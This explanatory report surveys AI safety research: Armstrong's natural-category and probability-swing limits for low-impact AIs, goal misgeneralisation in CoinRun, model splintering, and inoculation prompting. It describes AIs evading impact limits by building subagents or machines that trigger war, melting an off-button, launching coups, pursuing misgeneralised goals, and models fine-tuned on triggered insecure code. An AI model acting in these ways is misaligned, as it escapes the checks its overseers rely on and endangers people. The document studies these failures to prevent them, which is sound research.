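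With ∧ for "and", ¬ for "not", and *E* for the evidence the AI might find, the definition of *L* is

*L*(*E*) = log [ P(C∧*Z* | *E*) · P(¬C∧¬*Z* | *E*) / ( P(C∧¬*Z* | *E*) · P(¬C∧*Z* | *E*) ) ]

Armstrong's criterion is to choose variables that minimise the *variance* of *L*. The variance is the average squared distance of *L* from its mean, over all the evidence the AI expects. It is zero if *L* stays the same whatever the AI learns.

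Suppose that nuclear war is independent of C, and that the evidence will put its probability at either 0.1 or 0.9, with equal chances.

| | *L* for "nuclear war" | *L* for "nuclear war XOR C" |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence puts war at 0.1 | 0 | 4.39 |
| Evidence puts war at 0.9 | 0 | −4.39 |
| Variance | 0 | 19.3 |

In the first row, if the president has died, "nuclear war XOR C" is true only if there is peace, so its odds are 9 to 1. If the president is alive, it is true only if there is war, so its odds are 1 to 9. The first odds are 81 times the second, and *L* is the logarithm of 81, which is 4.39. When the probability of war given the evidence is 0.9, the two odds swap and *L* changes sign.

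The variable *N* also has a variance of 19.3, since swapping "true" and "false" only reverses the sign of *L*. Swapping C and not-C doesn't change the variance for the same reason, so the test works equally well for extending good behaviour between C and not-C in either direction. The result doesn't depend on language either. An AI that used *N* as a basic concept would get the same numbers, provided it expected the same evidence.

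When a variable can take more than two values, such as peace, limited war and nuclear war, the test checks several versions of *L*. Armstrong suggests using the largest of their variances.

### Why one check of independence is not enough

Testing only whether a variable is independent of C before any evidence comes in would not rule out "nuclear war XOR C". In the example above, war starts with a probability of 0.5, so *L* is initially zero for that variable too.

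Neth's *Random Emeralds* uses a similar idea of independence and gives an example that shows when the simpler test works. You will examine two emeralds in random order, and you think there is a 60% chance that both are blue and a 40% chance that both are green. An emerald is grue here if it is green and examined first, or blue and examined second. If you learn that a particular emerald is green, you learn nothing about when you will examine it. If you learn that it is grue, the chance that you will examine it second rises from 50% to 60%, because it is more likely to be blue.

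The difference disappears if the two colours are equally likely, because learning that the emerald is grue then gives you no information about the order. Armstrong's test therefore considers how *L* changes as evidence arrives. Any evidence that makes one colour more likely would reveal the problem.

### Variables that depend on C

A natural category does not have to be independent of C. Suppose the probability of war is 0.5 if the president dies and 0.1 if the president lives. The odds of war are then 1 to 1 and 1 to 9, so *L* is log 9, or 2.20. Suppose a seismometer then gives a reading that is three times as likely if there has been a war, whether or not the president has died. The odds become 3 to 1 and 1 to 3, and *L* is still 2.20. The variance is zero as long as the evidence multiplies the odds by the same factor in both cases.

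The test has to allow such fixed links, because the president's death affects many things that a nice AI should care about. But this also allows close substitutes for C, such as the newspaper reports discussed earlier. If the newspapers are right 99.9% of the time, *L* for "newspapers report the death" is about 13.8, and the variable passes as long as *L* stays at that value. The AI could then lose points for war when newspapers report the death and for peace when they don't. Both variables pass the test, but the combination works almost exactly like *N*. Armstrong's later limit on how much a variable's probability may shift between C and not-C helps exclude such substitutes.

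The test can also reject an ordinary variable if the AI expects to learn how that variable depends on C. Suppose the designers don't know whether the vice-president is a warmonger, and both possibilities are equally likely. The AI will later see evidence that settles this. If the president dies, the probability of war is 0.9 with a warmonger as vice-president and 0.1 otherwise. If the president lives, it is 0.1 in either case. *L* for "nuclear war" is then 4.39 or 0, which gives a variance of 4.8. Armstrong uses nuclear war as an example of a natural category, but it fails the test in this scenario, which is much like his, because the AI expects to learn what the vice-president is like.

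The result can even be the opposite of what the designers want. Suppose one of the two leaders is a warmonger and the evidence will show which.

| Evidence | War if president dies | War if president lives | *L* for "nuclear war" | *L* for "nuclear war XOR C" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vice-president is the warmonger | 0.9 | 0.1 | 4.39 | 0 |
| President is the warmonger | 0.1 | 0.9 | −4.39 | 0 |
| Variance | | | 19.3 | 0 |

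"Nuclear war XOR C" now gets the perfect score and "nuclear war" gets the bad score. As with the diamonds, the XOR variable indicates a real property. It is usually true if the president is the warmonger and usually false if the vice-president is, whoever ends up in office. But people want the AI to prevent nuclear war, and an AI that follows the test would use the XOR variable instead.

The same sensitivity is sometimes useful. A commenter on *Presidents, asteroids, natural categories, and reduced impact* proposed the variable "somebody has built a machine with source code *S*", where *S* is a fixed string of text. The variable does not mention C, even if the machine described by *S* would check C and act on it. Armstrong replied with the example of a machine that starts a nuclear war only if C holds. If C holds and the AI later sees a war, this is evidence that the machine exists, but if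 C fails, a war is not evidence of this. *L* therefore changes, and the test counts against the variable.

### Variables that are natural almost all the time

In practice, no variable is likely to score exactly zero. As Armstrong pointed out, somebody will eventually write a note saying that an object is green if and only if the sun has not set. If the AI believes the note at all, *L* changes. Suppose one piece of evidence in 1,000 is a note of this kind about war and the president's death, strong enough to move *L* from 0 to 4.39. The variance for "nuclear war" is then about 0.02.

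Designers therefore have to accept small variances, but a dangerous variable can have a small variance too. For example, a variable could normally mean nuclear war, but mean peace if the president lives and a lottery with odds of one in 1,000 produces a particular number. If the AI expects to hear the lottery result, and there are no strange notes, this variable also scores about 0.02. An AI that lost points whenever the variable was true would be safe until that number came up, and would then try to start a war. No threshold can therefore accept the first variable and reject this one.

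Armstrong's solution also rejects *Z* if another variable has a lower variance and either is true in exactly the same C-worlds or matches *Z* on any of the other three combinations of C and *Z*. If the president dies, the lottery variable is identical to nuclear war, which has a lower variance on the same evidence, so the lottery variable fails.

He was not sure this definition captured what he wanted, and the example of the uncertain vice-president shows how it can go wrong. Consider the variable "the president's death leads to nuclear war, or would have led to it". If the president dies, this is true exactly when there is a nuclear war. If the president lives, it is true when the vice-president would have started one. Evidence about the vice-president changes its probability to 0.9 or 0.1 whether or not the president dies, so *L* is always zero. The extra requirement therefore rejects "nuclear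 war", which has a variance of 4.8 here, because this variable does better.

An AI with the replacement variable in its values would not try to stop a living president from starting a nuclear war, because its values would depend only on what the vice-president would have done. The AI with an edited model had a similar fault, since it also acted on events in a world where the president had died.

### Which evidence to expect

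The examples so far assume that the AI expects evidence about war. If it expected to learn only about the president's health, the probability of war would never change. *L* would then stay constant for both *N* and nuclear war, and both would pass the test. A designer who left out one kind of evidence could therefore let through a variable that the AI would later use dangerously.

A powerful AI could also change the evidence. Armstrong imagined one that hid every object in a box, smashed all the clocks and installed "current bleen detectors" everywhere. People could then easily find out whether an object was currently bleen, but not its colour or the time. In the war example, the equivalent would be a detector that reported only "nuclear war XOR C". If the AI expected no other evidence, and the detector's readings were independent of C, the two columns of the original example would swap,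 giving "nuclear war" a variance of 19.3 and "nuclear war XOR C" a variance of zero.

Philosophers have drawn similar conclusions about grue. Rheinwald (1993) argued in *An epistemic solution to Goodman's new riddle of induction* that whether a concept supports predictions depends on background information. On this view, we should not use grue to make predictions in our actual situation, but someone with different information might be right to.

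The result also depends on the AI's prior, the probabilities it starts with. In a two-emerald example, Neth compares two priors that both seem to express ignorance. If you treat "both green", "both blue" and "one of each" as equally likely, seeing a green emerald raises the probability that the next is green from 1/2 to 2/3. If you instead treat "both grue", "both bleen" and "one of each" as equally likely, seeing a green emerald lowers it to 1/3. An AI that started with the second prior could draw wrong conclusions from good evidence and then use them in Armstrong's test.

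Neth argues that we have a good reason to reject such priors when we sample emeralds at random and their colour is independent of when we examine them. Suppose "all emeralds are grue" means that the first five of the ten emeralds we examine are green and the other five are blue. Five green and five blue emeralds can appear in 252 orders, and random sampling makes these orders equally likely. The grue hypothesis therefore cannot have a prior probability above 1/252, while "all emeralds are green" has no such limit.

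Neth argues that it would be strange to believe that being grue, rather than being green, is independent of when we examine an emerald, because an emerald's colour could then help to predict when we will pick it at random. But Neth does not claim to show what ultimately justifies our own belief that being green is independent of this timing. The designers of a nice AI would need to give it similar beliefs about presidents and wars, and to choose the expected evidence themselves so that the AI could not change the result by smashing clocks.

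## The asteroid design rebuilt with limits on probability shifts

The test for natural categories lets through close substitutes for C, such as a reliable newspaper's report that the president has died. In *Presidents, asteroids, natural categories, and reduced impact*, Armstrong added a limit on how much a variable's probability may differ between C and not-C. He then used both to rebuild the asteroid design for robots that move around and can see each other.

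### Niceness with rare exceptions

Armstrong calls an AI perfectly nice if it would behave well whatever probabilities it assigned to C and to the variables in its goal. He expects designers to build only an "expectedly nice" AI, which may fail in situations that are rare under C, even if they are common under not-C.

An AI designed for worlds where the president dies may treat the vice-president's promotion as a fixed fact, like the law of gravity. If the president lives, the AI faces a situation its designers had good reason to ignore.

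Armstrong's remedy is to limit the *probability swing*, the ratio between a variable's probability under C and under not-C. For every set of values *a*₁, *a*₂ and so on that the variables *Z*₁, *Z*₂ and so on might take, he requires

1/100 ≤ P(*Z*₁ = *a*₁, *Z*₂ = *a*₂, … | C) / P(*Z*₁ = *a*₁, *Z*₂ = *a*₂, … | not-C) ≤ 100

If the combinations of values that make the AI misbehave have a total probability of *ε* under C, their total probability under not-C is at most 100*ε*. A failure rate of one in 100,000 could therefore grow to one in 1,000, which may be tolerable, but a rate of one in 50 could grow to certainty.

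This guarantee requires the limit to apply to combinations of signs as a whole, as Armstrong's notation suggests. Otherwise, the AI could reconstruct C from many weak signs. A newspaper that is right 99.9% of the time about the president's death has a swing of 999, so the limit excludes it. One that is right 95% of the time has a swing of 19 and is allowed. Two such newspapers that make mistakes independently have a joint swing of 19 × 19 = 361, so the AI's goal may mention one of them but not both.

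The limit also lets the impact penalty discourage some of the harm in the actual world. Suppose Alice's robot would do something drastic in a situation that arises half the time under not-C. If the situation depends only on permitted variables, it also arises at least 0.5% of the time under C, where Alice's penalty applies. That adds about 0.005 to *R*. With a penalty weight *μ* of 500, the plan would lower Alice's score by 2.5 points, more than a perfect answer could add. With a weight of 10, it would lower the score by 0.05 points, which a small advantage elsewhere could outweigh.

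Combining two events in one variable can hide a large swing in the probability of one of them. Suppose the variable is "it rains, or another robot comes within ten metres". The chance of rain is always 30%, but the chance of a robot coming that close is 0.01% under C, when Bob is off, and 50% under not-C, when Bob is on. The combined variable then has a probability of about 0.30 under C and 0.65 under not-C, a swing of little more than a factor of 2. But when the variable is true, it is nearly always raining under C, whereas under not-C a robot has usually come close. Armstrong therefore forbids any variable that splits into natural parts with larger swings. The probability of the robot part changes by a factor of 5,000, so this variable fails. The rule supplements the similar requirement in *grue bleen and natural categories*.

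### Robots with restricted goals

In the original laser design, Alice and Bob only sent numbers. Now each has to write the goal of a robot that will "move around for a while, see things and interact" before it physically aims the laser. Alice, which is responsible for the x-coordinate, works under three rules, and Bob's are the mirror image:

1. Alice wants the laser to receive the correct x-coordinate.
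2. If Bob is off (C), Alice has a strong motive to keep its impact low.
3. Alice must write the robot's goal entirely in variables that pass the natural-category test, the swing limit and the rule against splitting.

Armstrong also changed the asteroid story so that the laser no longer works perfectly and the asteroid might miss anyway. Aiming correctly then cuts the chance of a strike by a factor of about 10. The variables below have invented probabilities that fit his description.

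| Variable | Probability if Bob is off | Probability if Bob is on | Largest swing | Allowed in the goal? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bob's robot is moving about nearby | 0.000001 | 0.99 | 990,000 | No |
| The asteroid hits the Earth | 0.9 | 0.09 | 10 | Yes |
| It rains at the laser site | 0.3 | 0.3 | 1 | Yes |

The robot's goal cannot refer to Bob's robot, so Armstrong expects the robot to have no motive to change its behaviour when it sees Bob's robot. He intends this to close the robot-building loophole in *High impact from low impact continued*.

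The robot can also trust what its camera shows, because the restriction applies only to what it values. It can see Bob's robot and steer around it without having to assume that the camera is broken.

The weaker laser is necessary. If aiming it cut the chance of a strike from 99.9% to 1%, the chance of survival would rise from 0.1% to 99%. That is a factor of 990, which exceeds the limit of 100, so the goal could no longer mention the strike. The largest reduction in risk that the limit allows is from about 99% to about 1%.

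Armstrong also had to specify what evidence the natural-category test should assume, because a powerful AI might otherwise change the evidence to suit itself. His example was a random sample of space at the moment both AIs switch on, defined as a theoretical process so that Alice could not physically affect it.

### Would the robot aim the laser?

A reader of the post thought the robot would leave the laser alone. Alice can justify aiming under C because a correct x-coordinate is nearly useless without Bob's. But the robot's goal is not allowed to depend on whether Bob is on, so it has to allow for the possibility that Bob's robot is working, in which case aiming has an enormous impact. The reader saw two incompatible accounts of the robot's choice in the design, one where aiming and waiting are both low-impact and a mild preference for aiming decides between them, and another where the preference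 for keeping still overwhelms the preference for aiming.

The objection exposed a mistake in Armstrong's original text, which said that Alice would *not* want the correct coordinate sent if Bob was off, the opposite of what the design needs. He had meant that Alice would not want it sent if Bob's correct coordinate were also there. He agreed with the reader and removed the sentence because the accurate version was too complicated.

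The correction doesn't settle whether the robot would aim the laser, since Alice's two goals still conflict in the actual world. Armstrong argued that firing the laser has a modest effect on humanity, "well within the parameters" of the permitted variables. This is true if the robot measures impact as a ratio, since the chance of a strike changes by a factor of 10, but not if it uses the penalty from the earlier designs, which measures differences. The chance of a strike falls from 0.9 to 0.09, a difference of 0.81. With a *μ* of 10, the robot would lose 8.1 points for a task worth at most 1, so it would let the asteroid come.

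Armstrong and Levinstein recognised this problem and suggested two ways to prevent the robot from concluding that low impact includes withholding the coordinate. Designers could restrict the robot to categories roughly independent of C, as Armstrong does here, or exempt a successful deflection from the penalty. The second remedy deals directly with the difference of 0.81, and Armstrong turned to a version of it when another reader found a more dangerous flaw.

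### A machine that starts a war

This reader asked whether Alice's robot could build another robot. Its goal might be "create a machine that does something drastic if and only if Bob is on", which it could achieve equally well whether Bob was on or off. Armstrong answered that the rules forbid phrases such as "if and only if Bob is on". The reader then proposed using the source-code variable discussed earlier. Armstrong rejected this because a later nuclear war would be evidence about the variable only if Bob was on.

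The reader objected that this argument also applies to the design itself. Whether the laser destroys the asteroid is good evidence about the x-coordinate only if Bob is on. By Armstrong's reasoning, "the x-coordinate is correct" should fail as well, and Alice could not tell the robot what its job is.

Armstrong accepted the point about the evidence. He concluded that the goal could not use "the asteroid is destroyed by a laser" but could still use "the asteroid hits the Earth", because the probability of a strike changes by a factor of only 10. The second conclusion is doubtful, because the Earth can survive either because the laser deflects the asteroid or because the asteroid would have missed anyway. The chance of a deflection might be 0.0009 if Bob is off and the laser's other coordinate is random, and 0.9 if Bob is on. This is a change by a factor of 1,000, so if "the laser deflects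 the asteroid" counts as natural, the rule against splitting also excludes "the asteroid hits the Earth".

Both sides of this exchange relied on evidence that appears after the AIs switch on, such as a war or a laser hitting its target. Armstrong's suggested sample of space contains neither. A test that uses only that sample may allow both the x-coordinate and the machine, while a test that includes later evidence may reject both. The designers would need some other reason to allow one and forbid the other.

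Armstrong then fell back on the swing limit, which forbids the machine if it changes the probability of nuclear war by too large a factor. (His comment forbids it if the factor is *less* than 100, which seems to be a slip.) The reader replied that a factor of 100 is far too generous for nuclear war, since it would allow a rise from 0.1% to 10%.

Armstrong conceded that this might be the fatal flaw. His proposed repair reduces the allowed swing to 2, so that a 0.1% risk of war could rise only to 0.2%. A limit of 2 would also rule out the rescue, since the most it allows is a reduction in the risk of a strike from two-thirds to one-third. He therefore exempted the deflection, by the same method as the announced results described earlier. If *A* is an announcement within a week that the asteroid missed, the rule becomes

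1/2 ≤ P(*Z*₁ = *a*₁, … | C, *A*) / P(*Z*₁ = *a*₁, … | not-C, *A*) ≤ 2

The exemption permits the rescue and also lets the robot value outcomes that depend on the Earth surviving. Without it, the probability of "London is still standing next month" would be about 0.1 if Bob is off and 0.91 if Bob is on, a difference of a factor of about 9. Almost any other outcome that depends on the Earth surviving would shift similarly, and a limit of 2 would exclude them all from the robot's goal. Given *A*, London is almost certainly standing in both cases, so the goal can include it. The method also suits this version of the story better than the original, because the asteroid now has a reasonable chance of missing without the AIs' help.

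Doubling can still do harm if designers repeat it, since seven doublings would raise a 0.1% risk of war to 12.8%. The reader had suggested using a series of AIs that each slightly raise the probability of a wanted event, but could not see how to stop them from also raising the probability of the dangerous machine.

The two did not discuss a deeper difficulty. They treated the swing limit as a cap on what the robot may *cause*, but Armstrong introduced it as a limit on what the robot's goal may *mention*. If Alice calculates the probabilities before choosing a plan, the probability of nuclear war hardly depends on whether Bob is on. The goal may then mention nuclear war, and the limit does not restrict what the robot does about it. If the probabilities instead take the robot's plans into account, a machine that starts a war only when Bob is on gives "nuclear war" a huge swing. The limit would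 then exclude nuclear war from the robot's goal, although the designers wanted it to exclude the machine.

Forbidding further robots outright would be simpler, but designers would have to define what counts as one. In *Tackling the subagent problem*, Armstrong warned that an AI could exploit an imperfect definition by building something just outside it. For example, designers might require that the AI have little influence on the world if it stops running. The AI could then build powerful helpers and have them carefully reverse their own effects if anyone destroyed the AI.

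### Ways to fail

Armstrong described two possible failures as graceful. If Alice cannot write a low-impact goal in the permitted variables, it does nothing. If Alice evades the attempt to give it more impact, it remains an ordinary low-impact AI that achieves little. Neither failure adds a new danger, but both leave the asteroid on course.

The dangerous failure occurs if the rules against splitting variables don't work. A mixed variable could then enter the robot's goal, and nothing would guarantee low impact when Bob is on. The danger would come from "an absence of optimisation pressure". Armstrong stressed that Alice would not be trying to cause harm, since it has no preference about what happens in worlds where Bob is on.

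This may be too reassuring, because Alice can gain slightly under C by leaving out safety checks that matter only when Bob is on, as in the original laser design. If a faulty variable allowed this, Alice would have a small incentive to build the more dangerous robot.

Armstrong ended the post by saying he was not sure the idea was sound, "at least not yet", and asking for criticism. He later added a note at the top calling the post unclear and in need of rewriting. Armstrong and Levinstein cited it in a footnote to a paragraph describing research on the approach as ongoing.

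### The coup example as a test

Armstrong did not apply the rebuilt design to the coup example from *The president didn't die*, so the analysis below is not his. C is again the president's death on 1 April. The probabilities are invented and describe what would happen without the AI.

| Variable | If the president dies | If the president lives | Largest swing | Limit of 100 | Limit of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
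| The vice-president is in office on 2 April | 0.999 | 0.0001 | 9,990 | Excluded | Excluded |
| Nuclear war, if the vice-president is set on it | 0.9 | 0.001 | 900 | Excluded | Excluded |
| Nuclear war, if the vice-president is only reckless | 0.05 | 0.001 | 50 | Allowed | Excluded |
| A coup on 2 April | 0.001 | 0.0001 | 10 | Allowed | Excluded |

The AI's goal is not allowed to refer to who holds the presidency. This restriction covers only what the AI values, so the AI can still read the newspapers, see who is in office and use that to predict a war. It can therefore still follow the safe rule, "launch a coup if the vice-president takes office", as long as its goal can refer to the war.

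With a reckless vice-president and a limit of 100, the permitted variables let the AI distinguish a useful coup from a pointless one. Suppose that, as before, the AI loses 100 points for a nuclear war and 1 point for a coup, and that a coup would prevent the war. If the president dies, the AI would lose 100 × 0.05 = 5 points on average by doing nothing, so it launches the coup. If the president lives, it would lose only 0.1 points on average by doing nothing, so it leaves the government alone.

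But they do not make the AI choose that goal. "Bring about a coup on 2 April" also uses a permitted variable, and the designers still cannot tell the two goals apart by watching the AI under C.

If the vice-president is set on war, the limit excludes nuclear war from the AI's goal. Replacing war with a consequence, such as "millions of people die in April", doesn't help, because the consequence's probability shifts by about as much as the probability of war. The goal therefore can't include the war when the president's death makes it far more likely, which is when the coup is most useful. If the limit is tightened to 2, the same problem also arises with the reckless vice-president.

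Including the AI's own plans in the probabilities creates a circular problem. If the AI prevents the war, the chance of war after the president's death might fall to 0.01, a swing of only 10, so the goal can mention war after all. But the AI now launches a coup almost every time the president dies and almost never otherwise, so the goal can no longer mention coups. With no penalty for coups, the AI would overthrow even a living president if that made war slightly less likely. Coups would then be equally common in both cases, so the goal could mention them again, and the AI would go back to launching one only when the president dies.

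The limit works better in the example of the AI that manages accounts at the White House, because the right behaviour there serves the same purpose whether or not C holds. "The old president's security pass no longer works" might have a probability of 0.9 if the president has died and 0.001 otherwise, so the limit excludes it. "Whoever is president can reach the armed forces by phone" is about equally likely in both cases, so the goal may include it. An AI that valued this would not cut off a living president.

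Designers might try exempting the wanted effect in the coup case, as Armstrong did for the asteroid. He could do that because everyone knew in advance that they wanted the asteroid deflected. In the coup case, the designers would have to identify the war as the thing to prevent, but they don't know why their AI launches a coup.

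## Training systems to extend concepts and values to new situations

In Armstrong's coup example, the designers cannot tell which goal an AI has by watching it under C. Developers who train an AI face the same difficulty, because many different rules would usually have produced the same behaviour in training. Training corresponds to C, since the developers know how the AI behaves there, and situations in deployment that training did not cover correspond to not-C.

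A standard demonstration uses the video game CoinRun. The player starts at the left end of each level, avoids monsters and other obstacles, and earns a reward only for reaching a coin. In the usual version, the coin is always at the right end, so "get the coin" and "go to the right-hand end" earn the same reward, just as the two coup rules agree whenever the president dies. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reports that when researchers trained an agent this way and then put the coin in random places, the agent often missed the coin and ran skilfully to the end of the level. The paper calls this *goal misgeneralisation*, meaning that the agent keeps its skills in the new situation but uses them to pursue a goal nobody intended.

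More varied training can prevent this. According to *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), an agent trained with coins placed anywhere in the last 20% of the level could later find them anywhere in the level. That small variation was enough to separate the two rules. But somebody had to realise that the coin's position mattered, and the game had to reward the right behaviour in the extra levels. Designers who don't know what counts as nice when the president lives couldn't reward it.

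### Model splintering

In 2020, Armstrong introduced the term *model splintering* for a broader version of this problem. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, define splintering as occurring when an environment changes so much that concepts stop being valid.

One of his examples is a robot that sorts red cubes from blue eggs. Suppose it earns a point for each red object it puts in a bin. In a batch of 40 red cubes and 60 blue eggs, "count the red objects" and "count the cubes" both give 40. In a later batch of 30 red cubes, 10 red eggs and 5 blue cubes, the first rule gives 40 and the second gives 35. The rewards from the first batch do not determine which rule is right.

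Armstrong described a model of the world as a set of features *F*, such as colour and shape, a set of environments *E* where the model works, and probabilities *Q* that connect the features. When the AI adopts a more detailed model, it needs a new reward function *R\** that agrees with the old function *R* wherever the old model applied:

*R\**(*e*) = *R*(*q*(*e*))

Here *e* is an environment described in the new model, and *q*(*e*) is the same environment with the new details left out. Many functions meet this requirement, including grue-like ones such as "count every red object except this one". Armstrong therefore compares only the natural candidates. The AI can carry on if they roughly agree in the new environments, but should act more cautiously or ask a person if they disagree.

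This is less ambitious than defining a concept for every possible world, because the AI only has to handle the change it currently faces. Unlike the test for natural categories, it also doesn't require anyone to name a condition C in advance.

A commenter pointed out that an unnatural rule is sometimes the right one. If the factory's manager keeps one red cube and one blue egg in a display case for visitors, the robot should leave them there. "Sort every object except these two" looks as artificial as grue, but it is what the manager wants. Another commenter imagined an image classifier trained only on black cats and white dogs. When it first sees a white cat, it is in a new situation, although its model of the world has not changed. An AI that watched only for changes in its model would miss the new situation. Armstrong replied that he was mainly interested in what the AI itself could do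 in either case, and that he expected detection to be a matter of degree.

He also applied the idea to impact measures. Attainable utility preservation limits an agent's power in ordinary situations, but his examples with helper robots showed that an agent can gain power without changing the measured quantity, so the measure no longer tracks power. An AI that could extend the concept of power correctly would not need a perfect formula for it. Similarly, Armstrong doubted that any formula could make an agent treat the sushi and the vase correctly unless the agent knew that people want sushi eaten and vases kept whole. In 2015 he had hoped to extend nice behaviour without describing its content, but by this point he wanted the AI to learn some of that content from examples.

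### Concept extrapolation

Armstrong proposes *concept extrapolation* as a remedy, which means extending a learned concept safely to new environments. In AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022), he said that some cases are trivial, such as recognising a car painted a slightly different colour. In others, such as an extreme change in how the AI represents the world, even the right answer may be unclear. He considered the problem central to AI alignment, and mentioned researcher Nate Soares's worry that at some point an AI's capabilities will become much easier to generalise than its values.

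The CoinRun experiment tested an algorithm called ACE, from Armstrong's company Aligned AI, in five steps:

1. The agent trains on levels where the coin is at the right end, and keeps records of which situations earned a reward.
2. It explores 50 new levels with the coin in random places and saves the first 50 time steps of each. It receives no reward information there.
3. ACE compares the new records with the old ones and produces two candidate reward functions. In the experiment, one corresponded to reaching the right-hand end and the other to getting the coin.
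4. The agent either maximises the average of the two candidates or shows a person an image of success under each and asks which is right.
5. If a person has chosen, the agent trains for 100,000 time steps in the new levels, using the chosen function as its reward.

The averaging version is called "prudent". If each candidate is worth 1 point, reaching only the end of the level scores 0.5, getting only the coin scores 0.5, and doing both scores 1, so the agent tries to do both.

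The researchers tested each agent on 50,000 levels with randomly placed coins.

| Agent | Levels where it got the coin | Gain over the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline: random moves to the right | 55.50% | – |
| Standard agent | 59.13% | 3.63 points |
| Prudent ACE agent | 65.42% | 9.92 points |
| ACE agent with one human choice | 71.70% | 16.20 points |

The baseline is high because an agent moving right picks up many coins on the way. The standard agent did little better than the baseline, and in one level it kept jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin visible behind it. In the same level, the ACE agent went back for the coin, which is good evidence that it had learned the intended goal.

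ACE still missed the coin in more than a quarter of the levels. Armstrong and colleagues give no score for an agent trained on the true reward in the new levels, so it is hard to tell whether the remaining failures come from a wrong goal or a lack of skill. The comparison also favours ACE somewhat, because the standard agent could not practise in the new levels. ACE is proprietary, and the paper does not explain how it finds the two candidates, which is the hardest step.

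The human choice supplies the information that training left out. In the earlier example with 4¹⁰ possible lists of actions, a person might have to answer 20 yes-or-no questions to single out one. If an algorithm first narrows the possibilities to two sensible ones, the person has to answer only one question.

Armstrong did not apply ACE to the coup example, but the example can be used to compare asking a person with averaging the rules' scores. Suppose an AI has two candidate rules, "launch a coup on 2 April" and "launch a coup if the vice-president takes office", and the president is alive. If the AI described both outcomes, almost anyone would reject the coup, even without a definition of niceness. Averaging would work badly because no action satisfies both rules. If each rule gives 1 point for obeying it, launching the coup and doing nothing both average 0.5.

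Asking people also works only if they recognise the problem in what the AI shows them. They might see nothing wrong with a plan to repair the presidential helicopter on 2 April. And they could not choose the safe rule if ACE never produced it as a candidate.

### The value generalisation programme

Armstrong developed these ideas further in a 2026 series of posts, *Value Generalisation Program*. Its aim is to make AIs extend human values correctly to situations that neither people nor AIs have met before. Armstrong (2026), in *Value generalisation Theory of Change*, divides the task into three abilities:

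1. The AI recognises that it is in an unfamiliar situation and that the difference matters for its values.
2. It works out which features of the situation should determine its decision.
3. It reaches a good decision, then criticises and improves it, partly with outside feedback.

The first ability would be useful on its own, because the AI could stop and ask for help before doing damage. It could ask a better question if it also had the second.

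Armstrong claims that people are capable of "strong generalisation", which current language models lack and will probably not develop. He illustrated this with the story in which Plato defines a human as a featherless biped and Diogenes answers by holding up a plucked chicken. Armstrong gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 a disguised version, in which somebody grabs "one of his fellows" by the neck and argues that this small, pale and rather stupid fellow is not human. The model noticed the resemblance to the original story but still assumed that the fellow was a person.

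A single prompt, which Armstrong admits was misleading, is weak evidence for such a broad claim, and plenty of human readers might make the same assumption. But his case for the research does not depend on the claim. He thinks that if AIs are going to develop strong generalisation anyway, making them apply it to values becomes more urgent.

He expects values to be harder to extend than factual concepts. Scientists could abandon the idea of a vital force in living things when it stopped being useful. An AI told to prevent suffering can't abandon the concept of suffering just because it doesn't fit the AI's new model of the world. We also can't settle how to extend a moral concept by observation, the way we can test a factual one.

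Research on values could therefore make AIs more capable in general, which Armstrong regards as a serious drawback. He still wants to do this research early, while AIs are weaker and easier to control. He favours a company over an academic project because a company can keep dangerous results secret, and he suggests giving ownership of those results to an independent ethics board. He concedes that the board would have little power if the staff could continue the work elsewhere.

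In the series, Armstrong also reassesses his earlier work. He says he spent years looking for ways to solve alignment in separate pieces, and that low-impact AI worked only for very specific tasks set up in very specific ways. Indifference has a similar limit. An AI that is indifferent to being switched off will not try to stop people from pressing the off-button, but it might melt the button down to make a commemorative coin. It would have to understand the button's purpose in order to respect it.

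One reader objected that language models already have much of what Armstrong wants to build. They learn from an enormous amount of human writing, so their values should extend about as far as people's own, unless later training spoils them. Armstrong distinguishes between an AI that knows which action people would consider best and one that takes it. The reader's point still matters, because it is easier to make an AI act on a concept it already has.

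Another reader thought the chicken test was unfair because Diogenes' audience could see the bird, while the model had only a few words. Armstrong replied that an AI with a program to describe scenes would still fail when the description was wrong. A third reader asked what the research would involve and suggested training models on transcripts of people reasoning about new moral problems. Armstrong said this was not the plan, though such transcripts would help with the third ability. He declined to share all the details.

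That leaves ACE's past results as the main evidence for the programme. In one image test, every photograph of a tank was taken on a cloudy day, and ACE managed to separate "dark" from "contains a tank". Armstrong himself warns that a well-trained image model could probably pass this test just because it had seen enough tanks and forests. The test would not be a new situation for such a model, so passing it would not be evidence that the model can extend concepts.

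### Inoculation prompting

Experiments on language models give more direct evidence of how learned behaviour carries over from one condition to another. The researchers did not set out to study Armstrong's problem, so the comparisons with C below are this report's own.

The experiments start from *emergent misalignment*, a surprising effect of *fine-tuning* (further training on a narrow set of examples) in which bad behaviour extends far beyond the examples. For instance, a model fine-tuned to write code with hidden security flaws may also start praising Nazis or giving dangerous medical advice.

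Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, tried to contain an unwanted trait by adding an instruction to the training examples that asked for it, then removing the instruction when they tested the model. The instruction's presence corresponds to Armstrong's C, but they wanted to keep bad behaviour in C, whereas Armstrong wanted good behaviour to spread from C to not-C.

In a simple case, researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on answers to maths questions, with every answer written in Spanish and in capital letters. Without an added instruction, the model learned both habits and applied them to unrelated questions. When the researchers added "You always speak in Spanish" during training, the model later answered in English but still often used capitals. In a second case, half the training answers were in Spanish and half in French. A model trained without the instruction later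 used Spanish about 60% of the time and French about 40%. When the researchers added the instruction to the Spanish half only, the model later answered reliably in French.

The proposed explanation is that training changes a model most when the model gives the examples a low probability. A model instructed to speak Spanish already gives Spanish answers a high probability, so training on them has little effect on which language it uses. Capital letters are still unlikely under that instruction, so the model learns to use them.

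Including the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" during fine-tuning greatly reduced emergent misalignment from three sets of examples, one of which contained only odd tastes in art and music, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos. When the instruction was absent after training, the models still showed the narrow behaviour they had been fine-tuned on, such as writing insecure code.

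The instruction has to describe the trait. When the researchers replaced the sentence about subtle errors in the code with a harmless one, the effect disappeared. But a general description can be enough. In another test, they trained the model on 6,000 examples of insecure code, each marked with a secret trigger, and 6,000 examples of secure code without it. An instruction that mentioned only "an unusual token" prevented the trigger from causing wider misbehaviour.

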